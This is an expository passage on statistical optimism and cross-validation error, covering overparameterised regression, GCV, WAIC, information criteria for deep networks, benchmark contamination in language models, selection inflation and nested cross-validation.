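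*The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) proposes this majority rule as a benchmark for theories of cross-validation. They prove that for any rule that minimises the number of mistakes on its sample, K-fold cross-validation has a mean squared error of at least order √K/n on some distribution. A separate test set of n cases would achieve 1/n. Three folds are enough to reach order 1/n for the majority rule, but rules whose error changes a lot when they lose data need many folds, so no single number of folds is best for every problem.

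*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) calls it "a sound minimal requirement" that cross-validation do at least as well as the apparent error. In the coin-toss example, leave-one-out fails this requirement on average. Earlier guarantees say that leave-one-out is essentially no worse than the apparent error, but only with high probability, so it can still do worse when a rare tie occurs.

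One-nearest-neighbour prediction fails the stability condition too. Removing an observation changes the prediction at a new input with probability of about 1/n, but the change is large. Its mean square is therefore of order 1/n, and the root-mean-square change is of order 1/√n, which is just too slow. (An appendix by Iyengar and colleagues counts this rule as stable, but only because it squares the probability.)

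Ordinary random forests also come close to memorising. By default, the scikit-learn library grows each tree on a resample as large as the original data and keeps splitting until the tree reproduces every outcome in the resample. About 63% of the trees contain a given observation and predict its outcome exactly, so the forest's residual for that observation is about 37% of the residual from the remaining trees, and its squared residual is about 14% of theirs. The apparent error is therefore about 86% too low, whatever the sample size. In the experiment with 39 observations per tree, the same calculation gives an apparent error that is less than 1% too low. Anyone who applied the advice about plug-in estimates to a forest with default settings would be badly misled, but could use the out-of-bag error from the same fit instead.

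## Does the expansion hold for models with as many parameters as data?

The von Mises expansion assumes the number of parameters stays fixed as n grows. Many current models have as many parameters as observations, or far more. For these models, the leading term gives the wrong gap even in least squares.

### Least squares with p proportional to n

Suppose that p/n tends to a constant γ below 1, that the inputs are normal and that the linear model is correct. By the finite-sample formulas given earlier, the apparent error tends to σ²(1 − γ) and the true error at new inputs tends to σ²/(1 − γ). The leading term implies a true error of σ²(1 + γ) instead. With σ² = 1:

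| γ | Apparent error | True error | True error by the leading term | Gap | Leading term of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 1.90 | 9.90 | 1.80 |

At γ = 0.9 the gap is 5.5 times its leading term, and more data will not help unless n grows faster than p. The reason is visible in the series

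1/(1 − γ) = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

The leading-order approximation keeps only the γ term of the expansion. We can ignore γ² when p is fixed, because it is of order 1/n², but no term shrinks as n grows if p is proportional to n.

The expansion also assumes that the sample's curvature matrix is close to the true one, which isn't the case here. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and γ = 0.5, every eigenvalue of the true matrix is 1, but those of the sample matrix XᵀX/n range from about 0.09 to 2.9.

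σ²(1 + γ) is still exact for new outcomes at the old inputs, so Mallows's Cp works there even at γ = 0.9, but it fails badly for cases with new inputs.

### Why generalised cross-validation still works

Exact leave-one-out, as described earlier, divides each least-squares residual by 1 minus its leverage. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces every leverage by the average, p/n:

GCV = apparent error / (1 − p/n)².

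In the limit, the expected value of GCV is σ²(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)² = σ²/(1 − γ), which is the true error. Each observation pulls the fit towards itself, which multiplies its own residual by 1 − γ. GCV corrects for this shrinkage exactly, whereas the expansion assumes it is small.

Replacing the leverages by their average introduces little error if they are nearly equal. For normal inputs with n = 1,000 and p = 500, they average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.022. If some cases have much larger inputs than others, the leverages stay unequal, and exact leave-one-out is safer.

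For ridge regression, the effective degrees of freedom take the place of p. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) studies this version, called generalized cross-validation (GCV), in high-dimensional linear models that may be wrong. *Corrected generalized cross-validation for finite ensembles of penalized estimators* (2023) points out that GCV can be inconsistent when we average two or more ridge fits.

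Suppose we split the data in half, fit least squares to each half with half as many coefficients as observations in that half, and average the two predictions. With σ² = 1, the true error is 1.5, but GCV gives 1.556 however large the sample is. Each observation is used in only one of the fits, so its residual is shrunk in that fit but not in the other, and no single factor can correct the average of the two.

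### Past the point of perfect fit

When p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the sample perfectly. Gradient descent started from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The apparent error is zero, so the optimism equals the true error.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analyse this fit. The simplest case has uncorrelated normal inputs with variance 1. Let S be the sum of the squared true coefficients. The true error then has three parts:

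- the noise in the new outcome, σ²;
- the signal the fit misses, S(1 − 1/γ), because n observations reveal the coefficients in only n of the p directions;
- the noise the fit has absorbed, σ²/(γ − 1).

With σ² = 1 and S = 4, the true error is 11.4 at γ = 1.1, 4.0 at γ = 2 and 4.7 at γ = 10. Always predicting zero would give 5. The error peaks near γ = 1 and falls again as p grows, a pattern that machine learning researchers call double descent. It falls because the absorbed noise spreads over more directions, so each new case picks up less of it.

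Between γ = 1.1 and γ = 2, the number of coefficients nearly doubles but the optimism falls by almost two thirds, so no penalty that grows with the parameter count could describe it. The optimism also depends on S, the strength of the signal. Interpolation is still a poor choice in this example, because a correct model with the same signal and γ = 0.5 has a true error of 2. Hastie and colleagues find potential benefits from extra parameters in some other settings.

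GCV divides zero by zero here, but it has a finite limit if we add a small ridge penalty and shrink it to zero, because the residuals and the denominator vanish at the same rate. Exact leave-one-out has a similar form. If a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y and b_i is the i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, the residual of observation i in a model fitted without it is a_i/b_i. For the example above, GCV tends to σ² + S(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1), which is the true error, so a sample that the model fits perfectly can still give a good estimate of the model's error on new data.

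### Kernel regression

Kernel ridge regression applies ridge regression to features φ(x) calculated from the inputs. There may be infinitely many features, because fitting and prediction need only the dot products φ(x)·φ(x′), which a kernel function computes.

Luo and Zhu extend their linear expansion to this method by putting φ(x) in place of x, with a fixed number of features. Their kernel formula contains the same doubtful penalty term as their ridge formula. It also disagrees with their linear result: with no penalty and a single feature of variance 1, it gives a gap four times as large. The general formula for the gap, −(1/n) E[∇m·IF], leads to a simpler expression. If λ multiplies the sum of squared coefficients and we add this penalty to the average loss, then

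expected optimism ≈ (2/n) tr((C + λI)⁻¹W),

where C = E[φφᵀ], e is the residual of the limiting fit, and W is the covariance matrix of φ(x)e. If the residual is almost pure noise with variance σ², the gap becomes 2σ²df/n, where df is the sum of c_j/(c_j + λ) over the eigenvalues c_j of C.

The number of features does not appear. Suppose there are infinitely many, with eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. With λ = 0.01 the effective degrees of freedom are 15, so with 1,000 observations the leading term should be accurate. With λ = 0.0001 they are 157, and the leading term starts to lose accuracy. If λ shrinks as n grows, as it usually must in a well-tuned method, the gap shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

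Kernels matter for neural networks because training a wide enough network amounts to kernel regression. The weights barely move during training, so the network's output is nearly linear in them, and the gradients at the starting weights serve as the features. The resulting kernel is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and theorists call this the NTK regime.

In their simulations with bent and straight lines, Luo and Zhu also fitted NTK regression and a neural network with 50 hidden units. NTK regression had less optimism than linear models of the wrong shape, but more than the network for every relation except a flat one. Results for the kernel therefore don't necessarily hold for a network of ordinary width.

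### Models in which H has no inverse

The expansion can also fail for a model with few parameters. Suppose outcomes are normal with variance 1, and the model sets their mean to ab, the product of two parameters. If the true mean is zero, every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 gives the correct mean. The expected loss is constant along the lines a = 0 and b = 0, so H has no inverse there and tr(H⁻¹V) is undefined. Statisticians call such a model singular.

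In this example, the fitted product is always the sample mean, so the gap in log loss is exactly 1/n, half of what AIC implies for two parameters. In other singular models, maximum likelihood can produce a larger gap than the parameter count implies. For example, if a network has a hidden unit it doesn't need, the unit's correct output weight is zero, and its incoming weights then have no effect. The fitting procedure can search over all values of those incoming weights for a function that happens to match the noise.

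The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe found a general result for Bayesian prediction, which averages the model's probabilities over the posterior distribution instead of using one fitted parameter. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) notes that in singular models this gives a smaller loss on new data than maximum likelihood does. Two constants describe it:

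expected loss on new data ≈ R(θ*) + r/n

expected loss on the sample ≈ R(θ*) + (r − 2ν)/n

The gap is therefore 2ν/n, still of order 1/n. The constant r, the real log canonical threshold, describes how much of the parameter space is nearly optimal. The volume of parameters whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^r, apart from logarithmic factors. In a regular model with p parameters, this region is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so r = p/2. In the product example, it is a cross along the two axes, a much larger region, so r is 1/2 instead of 1. The constant ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log-likelihood of an observation varies across the posterior.

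*Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) states that r and ν both equal p/2 in a correct regular model, so the gap is p/n, as in AIC. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) gives ν = ½ tr(H⁻¹V) for a regular model that may be wrong, so the gap is the same as in TIC.

We rarely know ν, but Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the gap from the posterior:

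WAIC = loss on the sample + (1/n) Σ (posterior variance of log f(Z_i; θ)).

WAIC requires no matrix inverse, and it differs from Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation by less than order 1/n. In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2010) also proved that two excesses add up to about 2r/n in every large sample. The first is the cross-validation score minus the loss of θ* on the sample, and the second is the true loss minus the loss of θ* on new data. So when a fitted model's true excess is below average, its cross-validation excess is above average by about the same amount.

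These results still let n grow with the model fixed. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) objects that such limits fail for overparameterised models. Bayesian linear regression with a flat prior and known variance 1 shows how serious the failure can be. When p/n tends to γ, the limits are:

| γ | Actual gap in log loss | Correction in WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.095 |
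| 0.5 | 0.477 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 1.304 | 0.495 |

At γ = 0.9, WAIC removes less than half of the gap. However, Okuno and Yano showed in 2023 that the posterior variance in WAIC does describe the gap in some overparameterised models. The two findings are compatible because the problem in the table is that every observation has a leverage of γ. A model with many parameters can have low leverages if its prior or penalty restrains most of the parameters.

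### From the network information criterion to tests on deep networks

In the early 1990s, Moody proposed an effective number of parameters for penalised neural networks, with the same form as ridge's degrees of freedom. In 1994 Murata and colleagues rediscovered Takeuchi's trace and used it to choose the number of hidden units, in what they called the network information criterion. Networks later became too large for anyone to calculate H, let alone invert it. Even for ResNet-8, a small image classifier, the exact calculation would take more than 200 terabytes of memory.

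Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) knew of no earlier test of the trace on deep networks when they wrote *On the interplay between noise and curvature*. They shrank images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly. They trained five small architectures on three datasets, with 5,000 to 50,000 images and several learning rates and batch sizes. Because most eigenvalues of H were close to zero, they discarded those below a fixed fraction of the largest. The resulting trace followed the measured gap closely across all these networks, and much better than the trace of H alone. In a separate test with 2,000 images of house numbers, the estimate was also more accurate than AIC as they varied the network's width and the share of random labels.

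But they calculated both matrices on test data. Anyone who has the test data can measure the gap directly, so the experiment supports the theory but doesn't provide a practical method. The eigenvalue cutoff also affects the size of the estimate.

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a much larger test, with more than 5,000 networks. For large ones they replaced tr(H⁻¹V) by the ratio tr(V)/tr(F), where F is the Fisher information matrix, which equals H for the networks they considered. Within each combination of architecture and dataset, they varied the training settings and correlated the ratio with the gap. These are some of the results:

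| Network and data | Parameters per training image | Correlation with the gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, tiny digits | 0.02 | −0.77 | −0.63 |
| 3 linear layers with skip connections, tiny digits | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 6 layers, digits | 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 photographs | 123 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,358 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The trace with a full matrix inverse also gave a negative correlation, −0.68, so the one in the first row is not due to the shortcut. Naganuma and colleagues attribute the pattern to the NTK regime, where they argue that the conditions for TIC hold. Networks with many parameters per image are more likely to approach this regime.

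The experiments are more convincing than this argument. The invertibility of the kernel matrix does not imply that F is invertible, because the two matrices share only their non-zero eigenvalues, and F must also have zero eigenvalues on a sample with fewer outputs than parameters. The leading term is also wrong for linear regression with γ above 1, which is an extreme case of the NTK regime.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the ratio is the right size, because a ratio ten times too large would have the same correlation. The ratio could still help to rank training settings. In one trial with ResNet-8, choosing by the ratio gave the best setting, while choosing by validation loss gave the third best. One trial is little evidence, though, and the ratio was again computed using validation data.

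*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) offers another explanation for the earlier correlations. When there are few classes, the many small eigenvalues dominate both traces, and their size follows the rate of misclassification. The ratio may then be a poor measure of how well the network separates the classes.

### Can the training data alone reveal the gap?

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that the ratio of traces for an overfitted network is essentially impossible to estimate from the training data. A two-class classifier shows the difficulty. If it gives class 1 probability π, a case contributes (y − π)² to V and π(1 − π) to H, apart from common factors. Suppose the network is 99% confident in every answer.

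- On the training set every answer is correct, and the ratio is 0.0001/0.0099, or 0.01.
- On new data 5% of answers are wrong, and the ratio is 0.0491/0.0099, or about 5.

The training data therefore give a value 500 times too small. If 1% of the network's answers on new data were wrong, as its confidence implies, the ratio there would be 1.

Shoham and colleagues return to Moody's idea and propose a quantity that is easier to estimate, the soft rank tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹), where λ is the strength of the penalty on the weights. The soft rank gives the leading term if the predicted probabilities are accurate on new data and the errors are unrelated to the derivatives of the network's output. Overconfident networks, which have the most optimism, violate the first condition.

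Refitting avoids these matrices. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, flip a few binary outcomes at a time, refit the network and measure how much each prediction changes with its own outcome. Their tests included networks with 26 weights on 200 cases. The resulting parameter count agreed with one derived from cross-validation only when the model described the data well. They conclude that flipping is the more robust measure. But the sensitivity to flips determines the gap in squared error, while their cross-validated count measures the gap in log loss, so the two can differ even if both are accurate.

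Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for overparameterised models, no bound calculated from the training data alone can be tight for every learning algorithm and every distribution. A criterion may still work for a particular kind of network, but someone has to check it on held-out data first.

The results of *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* suggest that held-out data are the better choice anyway. There, several information criteria were weak predictors of the ordinary gap on CIFAR-10 but did better at picking networks with a small gap on blurred or otherwise corrupted images. On a scale where 0 is the best available network and 1 the worst, the criteria averaged 0.24, random choice 0.39, and accuracy on ordinary validation images 0.18.

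### Language models: the first pass through the data

Naganuma and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues to suggest that large language models also have many parameters for each observation. But that paper's main model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is hard to interpret because tokens from the same document are not independent. For these models, the point at which the loss is calculated matters more than the ratio.

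During training, the software records a language model's loss on each batch of text before using that batch to update the weights. On the first pass through the data, the model has not yet learned from the text it is predicting. If the text arrives in random order and contains no duplicates, the recorded loss is an unbiased estimate of the current model's true error, however many parameters the model has. The minimisation argument doesn't apply, because the weights were fixed before the batch arrived.

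The sample mean works the same way if we predict each observation with the mean of the earlier ones. The loss on observation t then averages σ²(1 + 1/(t − 1)), the true error of a mean of t − 1 observations. With σ² = 1 and 100 observations, the losses from the second observation onwards average 1.05. The true error of the final mean is 1.01, so the average over the whole run overestimates it, because it includes losses from the earlier, worse models. Averaging only the latest losses removes most of this bias but is noisier. For a language model this noise matters little, since a single batch can contain millions of tokens.

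Scoring the final mean on the same 100 observations gives 0.99, the usual apparent error, so the final model's score is still optimistic after a single pass. The first-pass losses avoid this optimism because the software records each one before it updates the model on that observation.

### Repeated passes

On a second pass, the model has already learned from each text. We can calculate the effect for small steps near the optimum. A step of size η on example z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), which lowers the loss on z itself by about η∇ℓ(z)ᵀ∇ℓ(z). Each later step shrinks this effect by the factor I − ηH. After k further steps, the loss on z is therefore too low by about

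η tr((I − ηH)^k V)

on average. The model soon forgets the example in directions of high curvature, but in flat directions the effect lasts until the next pass. For the sample mean, the right step on observation t is 1/(2t). The same calculation with these shrinking steps gives 2σ²/n for every observation, early or late, which is the familiar gap.

More passes bring the model closer to the minimum of the sample loss. Gradient descent on least squares, started from zero, shows this clearly if every step uses the whole sample. After t steps of size η, the fit in direction j is 1 − (1 − ηe_j)^t times the full least-squares fit, where e_j is the curvature in that direction. These factors add up to the effective degrees of freedom. With three directions, curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and a step size of 1, they are:

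- 1.11 after one pass
- 1.75 after 10 passes
- 2.63 after 100 passes

The limit is 3, the number of coefficients. Stopping early therefore works like a ridge penalty.

Luo and Zhu measured the gap during repeated passes over a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten inputs. The gap grew substantially for their small network as training continued, stayed near zero for a linear model, and rose moderately before levelling off for NTK regression. Language models are far larger and see far more data, so these results show the direction of the effect but not its size. After the first pass, the training loss is no longer a fair estimate of the loss on new text, and a fair estimate requires text the model has never seen.

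### Test items in the training data

Developers usually score a language model on a separate benchmark, so the score should have no optimism. But the training text comes largely from the web, where benchmark questions and answers also appear. If the model has trained on a test item, its error on that item is an apparent error.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the model responds to a single item. Least squares gives an exact answer. Suppose r copies of a test case are in the training data, and let q be the variance of the prediction for that case in a model fitted without it, divided by σ². The copies shrink the error on the case by the factor 1/(1 + rq). For normal inputs q is close to γ/(1 − γ), which gives the following squared errors, as a share of what they would be without the leak:

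| Copies in the training data | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 25% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.01% |

A model with few parameters relative to its data hardly benefits from one copy of a benchmark in its training text, but many copies have a large effect even on such a model. A popular benchmark may appear on hundreds of web pages, so removing duplicates from the training text reduces the problem even when some copies remain.

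Suppose a model would answer 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly without any leak. If 20% of the questions leaked and the model answers 95% of those correctly, its score rises to 67%. With 500 questions, this inflation of 7 points is more than three times the standard error of about 2 points. Adding more questions from the same source would reduce the standard error but not the inflation.

Scoring the leaked and unleaked questions separately helps if we can tell them apart, but a search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations. Leaked questions may also be easier than the rest, so a difference in scores doesn't prove memorisation. A stronger check is to write new questions of the same kind after the training data were collected, and to have people confirm that they are equally hard.

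## How much does choosing among many models add?

If we try many models on the same test questions and report only the best score, that score is optimistic, even if no model has seen the questions before. Each score is fair on its own, but the highest tends to belong to a model that was lucky on those questions. Among equally good models, this inflation shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of test questions, so in large samples it can be much bigger than the gap from fitting.

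### The best of 100 equal models

Suppose K models have the same true accuracy, and we score all of them on the same n fresh cases. Each score has a standard error of s = σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the result on one case. Let M be the largest of the K errors (score minus true accuracy), and treat the errors as normally distributed.

1. For any λ > 0, exp(λM) is at most the sum of the K terms exp(λ × error), because it is one of them.
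2. Each term averages exp(λ²s²/2), so exp(λM) averages at most K exp(λ²s²/2).
3. By Jensen's inequality, exp(λE M) is no larger than the average of exp(λM). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E M ≤ (log K)/λ + λs²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K)/s, which gives

expected inflation ≤ s√(2 log K) = σ√(2 log K/n).

If the errors are independent, the inflation slowly approaches this bound as K grows. With a true accuracy of 0.70 and 1,000 cases, σ is √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458 and s is 1.45 percentage points. The table compares the bound with the exact average for independent normal errors, in percentage points.

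| Number of models | Expected inflation | σ√(2 log K/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

The best of 100 models therefore scores 73.6% on average, although each has a true accuracy of 70%. Trying 10,000 models instead adds only another 2 points. Halving the inflation requires four times as many test cases.

### Similar models and clear winners

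Models trained on similar data tend to get the same cases wrong, so their scores are correlated. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, we can split the error in each score into a part shared by all the models and a part specific to that model. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which model wins. The inflation comes only from the model-specific part, which has standard deviation s√(1 − ρ), so it is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

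For two independent models with 70% accuracy, exactly one would be right on 42% of cases. If this happens on only 10.5% of cases, then 1 − ρ = 10.5/42 = 0.25, and the inflation for 100 such models halves to 1.8 points. A negative correlation increases the inflation. The majority rule for coin tosses, discussed earlier, chooses between two predictors with ρ = −1, which raises the inflation by a factor of √2, to the 0.04 found there for 100 tosses.

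Inflation also depends on how far the best option is ahead of the others. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) simulated 1,000 estimates, each with a standard error of 1. One had a true value of μ, the others had a true value of zero, and the analyst reported the largest estimate. The inflation fell as μ rose from 1 to 4. Direct calculation gives an inflation of 3.2 at μ = 0, 1.1 at μ = 4 and only 0.03 at μ = 6. An option that is six standard errors ahead nearly always wins, so luck hardly affects the choice. In the accuracy example, though, six standard errors is a lead of almost 9 points.

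### The information bound

The number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to the inflation when the same one nearly always wins. Russo and Zou replace it with the mutual information I(T; φ) between the choice T and the full set of scores φ. Mutual information measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other, and it is zero if they are independent. Let μ_T be the true value of the chosen model and φ_T its score. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then

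|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ s√(2 I(T; φ)).

When we pick the model with the highest score, the scores determine the choice T, so the mutual information equals the entropy of T, which is the sum of P(T = k) log(1/P(T = k)) over the models. If the models are equally good and their errors are interchangeable, each is chosen with probability 1/K and the entropy is log K. This gives s√(2 log K) again.

If one of 100 models wins in 95% of samples and the others share the remaining 5% equally, the entropy falls from 4.6 to 0.43, and the bound falls from 3.0 to 0.9 standard errors.

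The bound can be zero even when the choice depends heavily on the data. With normal data, the sample mean is independent of the sample variance. An analyst who picks the variable with the largest sample variance and reports its mean has used no information about the errors in the means, so the reported mean is unbiased. Choosing on one dataset and reporting a score from another avoids bias for the same reason.

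Adding randomness to the choice also lowers the information. If we pick at random from the ten highest of 100 scores, the bound drops to s√(2 log 10), or 2.1 standard errors, but the choice is worse. In simulations with 1,000 real effects among about 100,000 null ones, Russo and Zou found that randomised selection had much less bias but picked fewer real effects when those effects were of moderate size.

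We rarely know the mutual information, and general limits on it can be very loose. For a straight-line boundary with two predictors and 1,000 cases, one limit that holds for any data and any fitting method allows a gap of 0.10 in the error rate. In Efron's simulated logistic regression, which has this kind of boundary, the leading term of the gap is 0.002 at the same sample size.

### Why the 1/n expansion fails

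Let a and b be the scores of two models. The higher one is

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

If the models are equally good, the first term equals their true accuracy on average. The difference a − b averages zero, but its absolute value is typically of size 1/√n. The absolute value has a corner at zero, so the best score has no ordinary derivative at a tie. The von Mises expansion relies on a first-order term that averages zero, and none exists here.

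If one model is truly better, then as the data grow, noise becomes very unlikely to change which model scores best, and the inflation falls to zero exponentially fast. This result is of little use when the difference between the models is about as large as the noise.

Selection also makes the fitted model change abruptly. Suppose we use Mallows's Cp to decide whether to include a single predictor in a regression with normal errors, and let z be the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. We include the predictor when z² exceeds the penalty of 2, so at that threshold the coefficient jumps from zero to √2 standard errors.

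For a smooth rule and normal errors, the effective degrees of freedom are the average rate at which the predictions change with their own outcomes. Here that rate is 1 when the predictor is in the model and 0 when it is out. A useless predictor enters the model with probability 0.157, as with AIC, so the ordinary derivative gives 0.157 degrees of freedom. Tibshirani and Rosset, in *Excess Optimism*, use an extended formula that also adds the size of each jump in the predictions times the probability density there. The two jumps, at z = √2 and z = −√2, add 2√2φ(√2) = 0.415. The true total is 0.572, so the ordinary derivative misses almost three quarters of it.

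### What tuning adds to a corrected score

Cp is an unbiased estimate of the error at the old inputs for any model fixed in advance. Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) extends this to other methods by replacing the number of coefficients with an estimate of the effective degrees of freedom. But if we calculate SURE for many tuning values and keep the lowest estimate, that estimate is usually too low. Tibshirani and Rosset define excess optimism, the gap that remains after the usual correction, as the expected error of the tuned model minus the average of the lowest SURE value.

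Its size depends on what we choose from. Their results assume normal errors with known variance, and per observation they are:

- If we tune one factor that shrinks all the least-squares predictions, the excess is at most 4σ²/n, the same as the gap from two extra coefficients.
- If we choose among nested models, which add predictors in a fixed order, and there is no signal, the excess is below 20σ²/n however many models there are.

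The second bound is loose. Without a signal, the differences in Cp along the sequence form a random walk, and Spitzer's identity, a standard formula for the maximum of such a walk, gives just over 3σ²/n.

Searching all subsets is far worse. With p useless predictors that are uncorrelated in the sample, each adds the 0.415 degrees of freedom calculated above, so the excess is 0.83pσ²/n. For example, with 100 observations, 50 such predictors, no intercept and σ² = 1, the lowest Cp averages 0.87, while the chosen model's true error averages 1.29. Using no predictors would give a true error of 1.00, so the search makes the predictions worse while appearing to improve them. If the 50 predictors had to enter in a fixed order, the excess would be only about 0.03, because there would be 51 models to choose from instead of about 10¹⁵, and neighbouring models in the sequence have nearly the same errors.

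The tuned model's expected error exceeds that of the best fixed tuning value by at most the excess optimism, because the lowest SURE value is on average no higher than the best fixed value's error. When tuning a single shrinkage factor, the difference is at most 4σ²/n.

Tibshirani and Rosset have seen no reasonable method with negative excess optimism but could not prove in general that none exists. To estimate the excess, they simulate new outcomes from the fitted model and repeat the tuning on each simulated dataset. The jumps don't invalidate this method. It worked reasonably well in their simulations, although it tended to underestimate the excess when there were many parameters and a real signal.

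### Choosing genes outside the cross-validation

Cross-validation gives a fair score only if the held-out cases are not used to build the model. Analysts can easily break this rule by choosing the variables using all the data and cross-validating only the final fit.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the effect on two published datasets. One had 62 colon tissue samples, some normal and some from tumours, with measurements of 2,000 genes. The other had 72 samples from two types of leukaemia, with measurements of 7,129 genes. A linear rule using three genes had a leave-one-out error of 6.5% on the colon data and 0% on the leukaemia data. But the search for those genes had used every sample, including the one left out.

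When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the search inside each fold of a ten-fold cross-validation, the error was about 15% for the colon data (with eight or more genes) and 5% for the leukaemia data. Even these figures may be slightly low, because they had first used all the samples to cut each list to 400 genes, to save computing time, and ignored the small bias this caused.

Choosing tuning values has a similar effect. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated 40 cases with 6,000 pure-noise variables, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. When they tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, the lowest error averaged 37.8% for one and 41.7% for the other, even though no classifier was tested on the cases used to fit it.

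The cure is nested cross-validation, which treats the tuning as part of the fit:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. Run the whole procedure on the remaining data. Select variables, cross-validate every tuning value, pick the best and refit.
3. Score the resulting model on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the scores.

Different outer folds may lead to different variables and tuning values, so the average error across folds estimates the error of the whole procedure. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that Stone described the idea before it had its current name, calling it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". The main drawback is computing time, since ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 20 tuning values require 2,010 fits.

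On the pure-noise data, nested cross-validation averaged 54.2%. Varma and Simon attribute the excess over 50% to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but the size of the training set can't matter when there is nothing to learn. A likelier reason is that the classes were balanced, so leaving out a case puts its class in the minority, as in the majority-rule example.

The choice between types of model also belongs inside the outer loop. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* compares ten types of classifier on real gene data and describes the effect of reporting only the best as "drastic".

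### The optimizer's curse

People also use estimated values to choose things other than models. A company may estimate the profit from several projects and pick the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average earn less than its estimate. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse. The chosen project may still be the best one available, but the company should expect less profit than it estimated.

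If we know how much the models' true accuracies vary, we can correct their scores. Suppose the true accuracies of 100 models are normally distributed around 70% with a standard deviation of τ = 1.45 points, the same as the standard error s. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2.05 points, and the highest score averages 75.1%. On average, half of its lead over 70% is luck, so the true accuracy of the top-scoring model averages 72.6%. In general, we estimate a model's true accuracy by multiplying its score's distance from the overall mean by τ²/(τ² + s²) and adding the result to the mean.

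If all the scores have the same standard error, this shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. Otherwise, less precise scores shrink more, so a different model can rank first.

### Reported gains with no possible benefit

Evaluating a decision about people is harder than scoring a prediction, because we see only the outcome of the decision someone took. Researchers often handle this with model-based evaluation. They fit a model that predicts the outcome of every possible decision, choose the decisions with the best predictions, and report a model's predictions as the benefit.

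For *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model, use it to optimise a decision and report the improvement. Of the 55 papers they found, 53 used model-based evaluation. Of those 53, 35 used the same fitted model to choose the decisions and to evaluate them.

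They then simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Some people and places did better than others, but no person was especially suited to any place. So when every location is full, moving people around can't change expected employment.

Bastani and colleagues fitted models to 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign another 1,000. With boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, the model-based evaluation showed employment gains of around 60%, when the true gain was zero. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22–75%. The other two types of model gave smaller false gains, although the ranking changed in other versions of the simulation.

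### Why sample splitting is not enough

One remedy is to choose the decisions with a model fitted to half of the data and evaluate them with a model fitted to the other half. This works if the models' errors are pure noise, because the second model has different noise, but it fails if both models make the same systematic mistake.

Bastani and colleagues give an example with a dose t between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to a maximum of 1 at t = 0.99 and then drops to zero at t = 1. A line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data with evenly spread doses, explains 96% of the variance. It predicts the highest benefit, 0.995, at t = 1, where the true benefit is zero. Splitting the unlimited data and fitting a line to each part gives the same line twice, so checking the first model's prediction against the second does not reveal the error.

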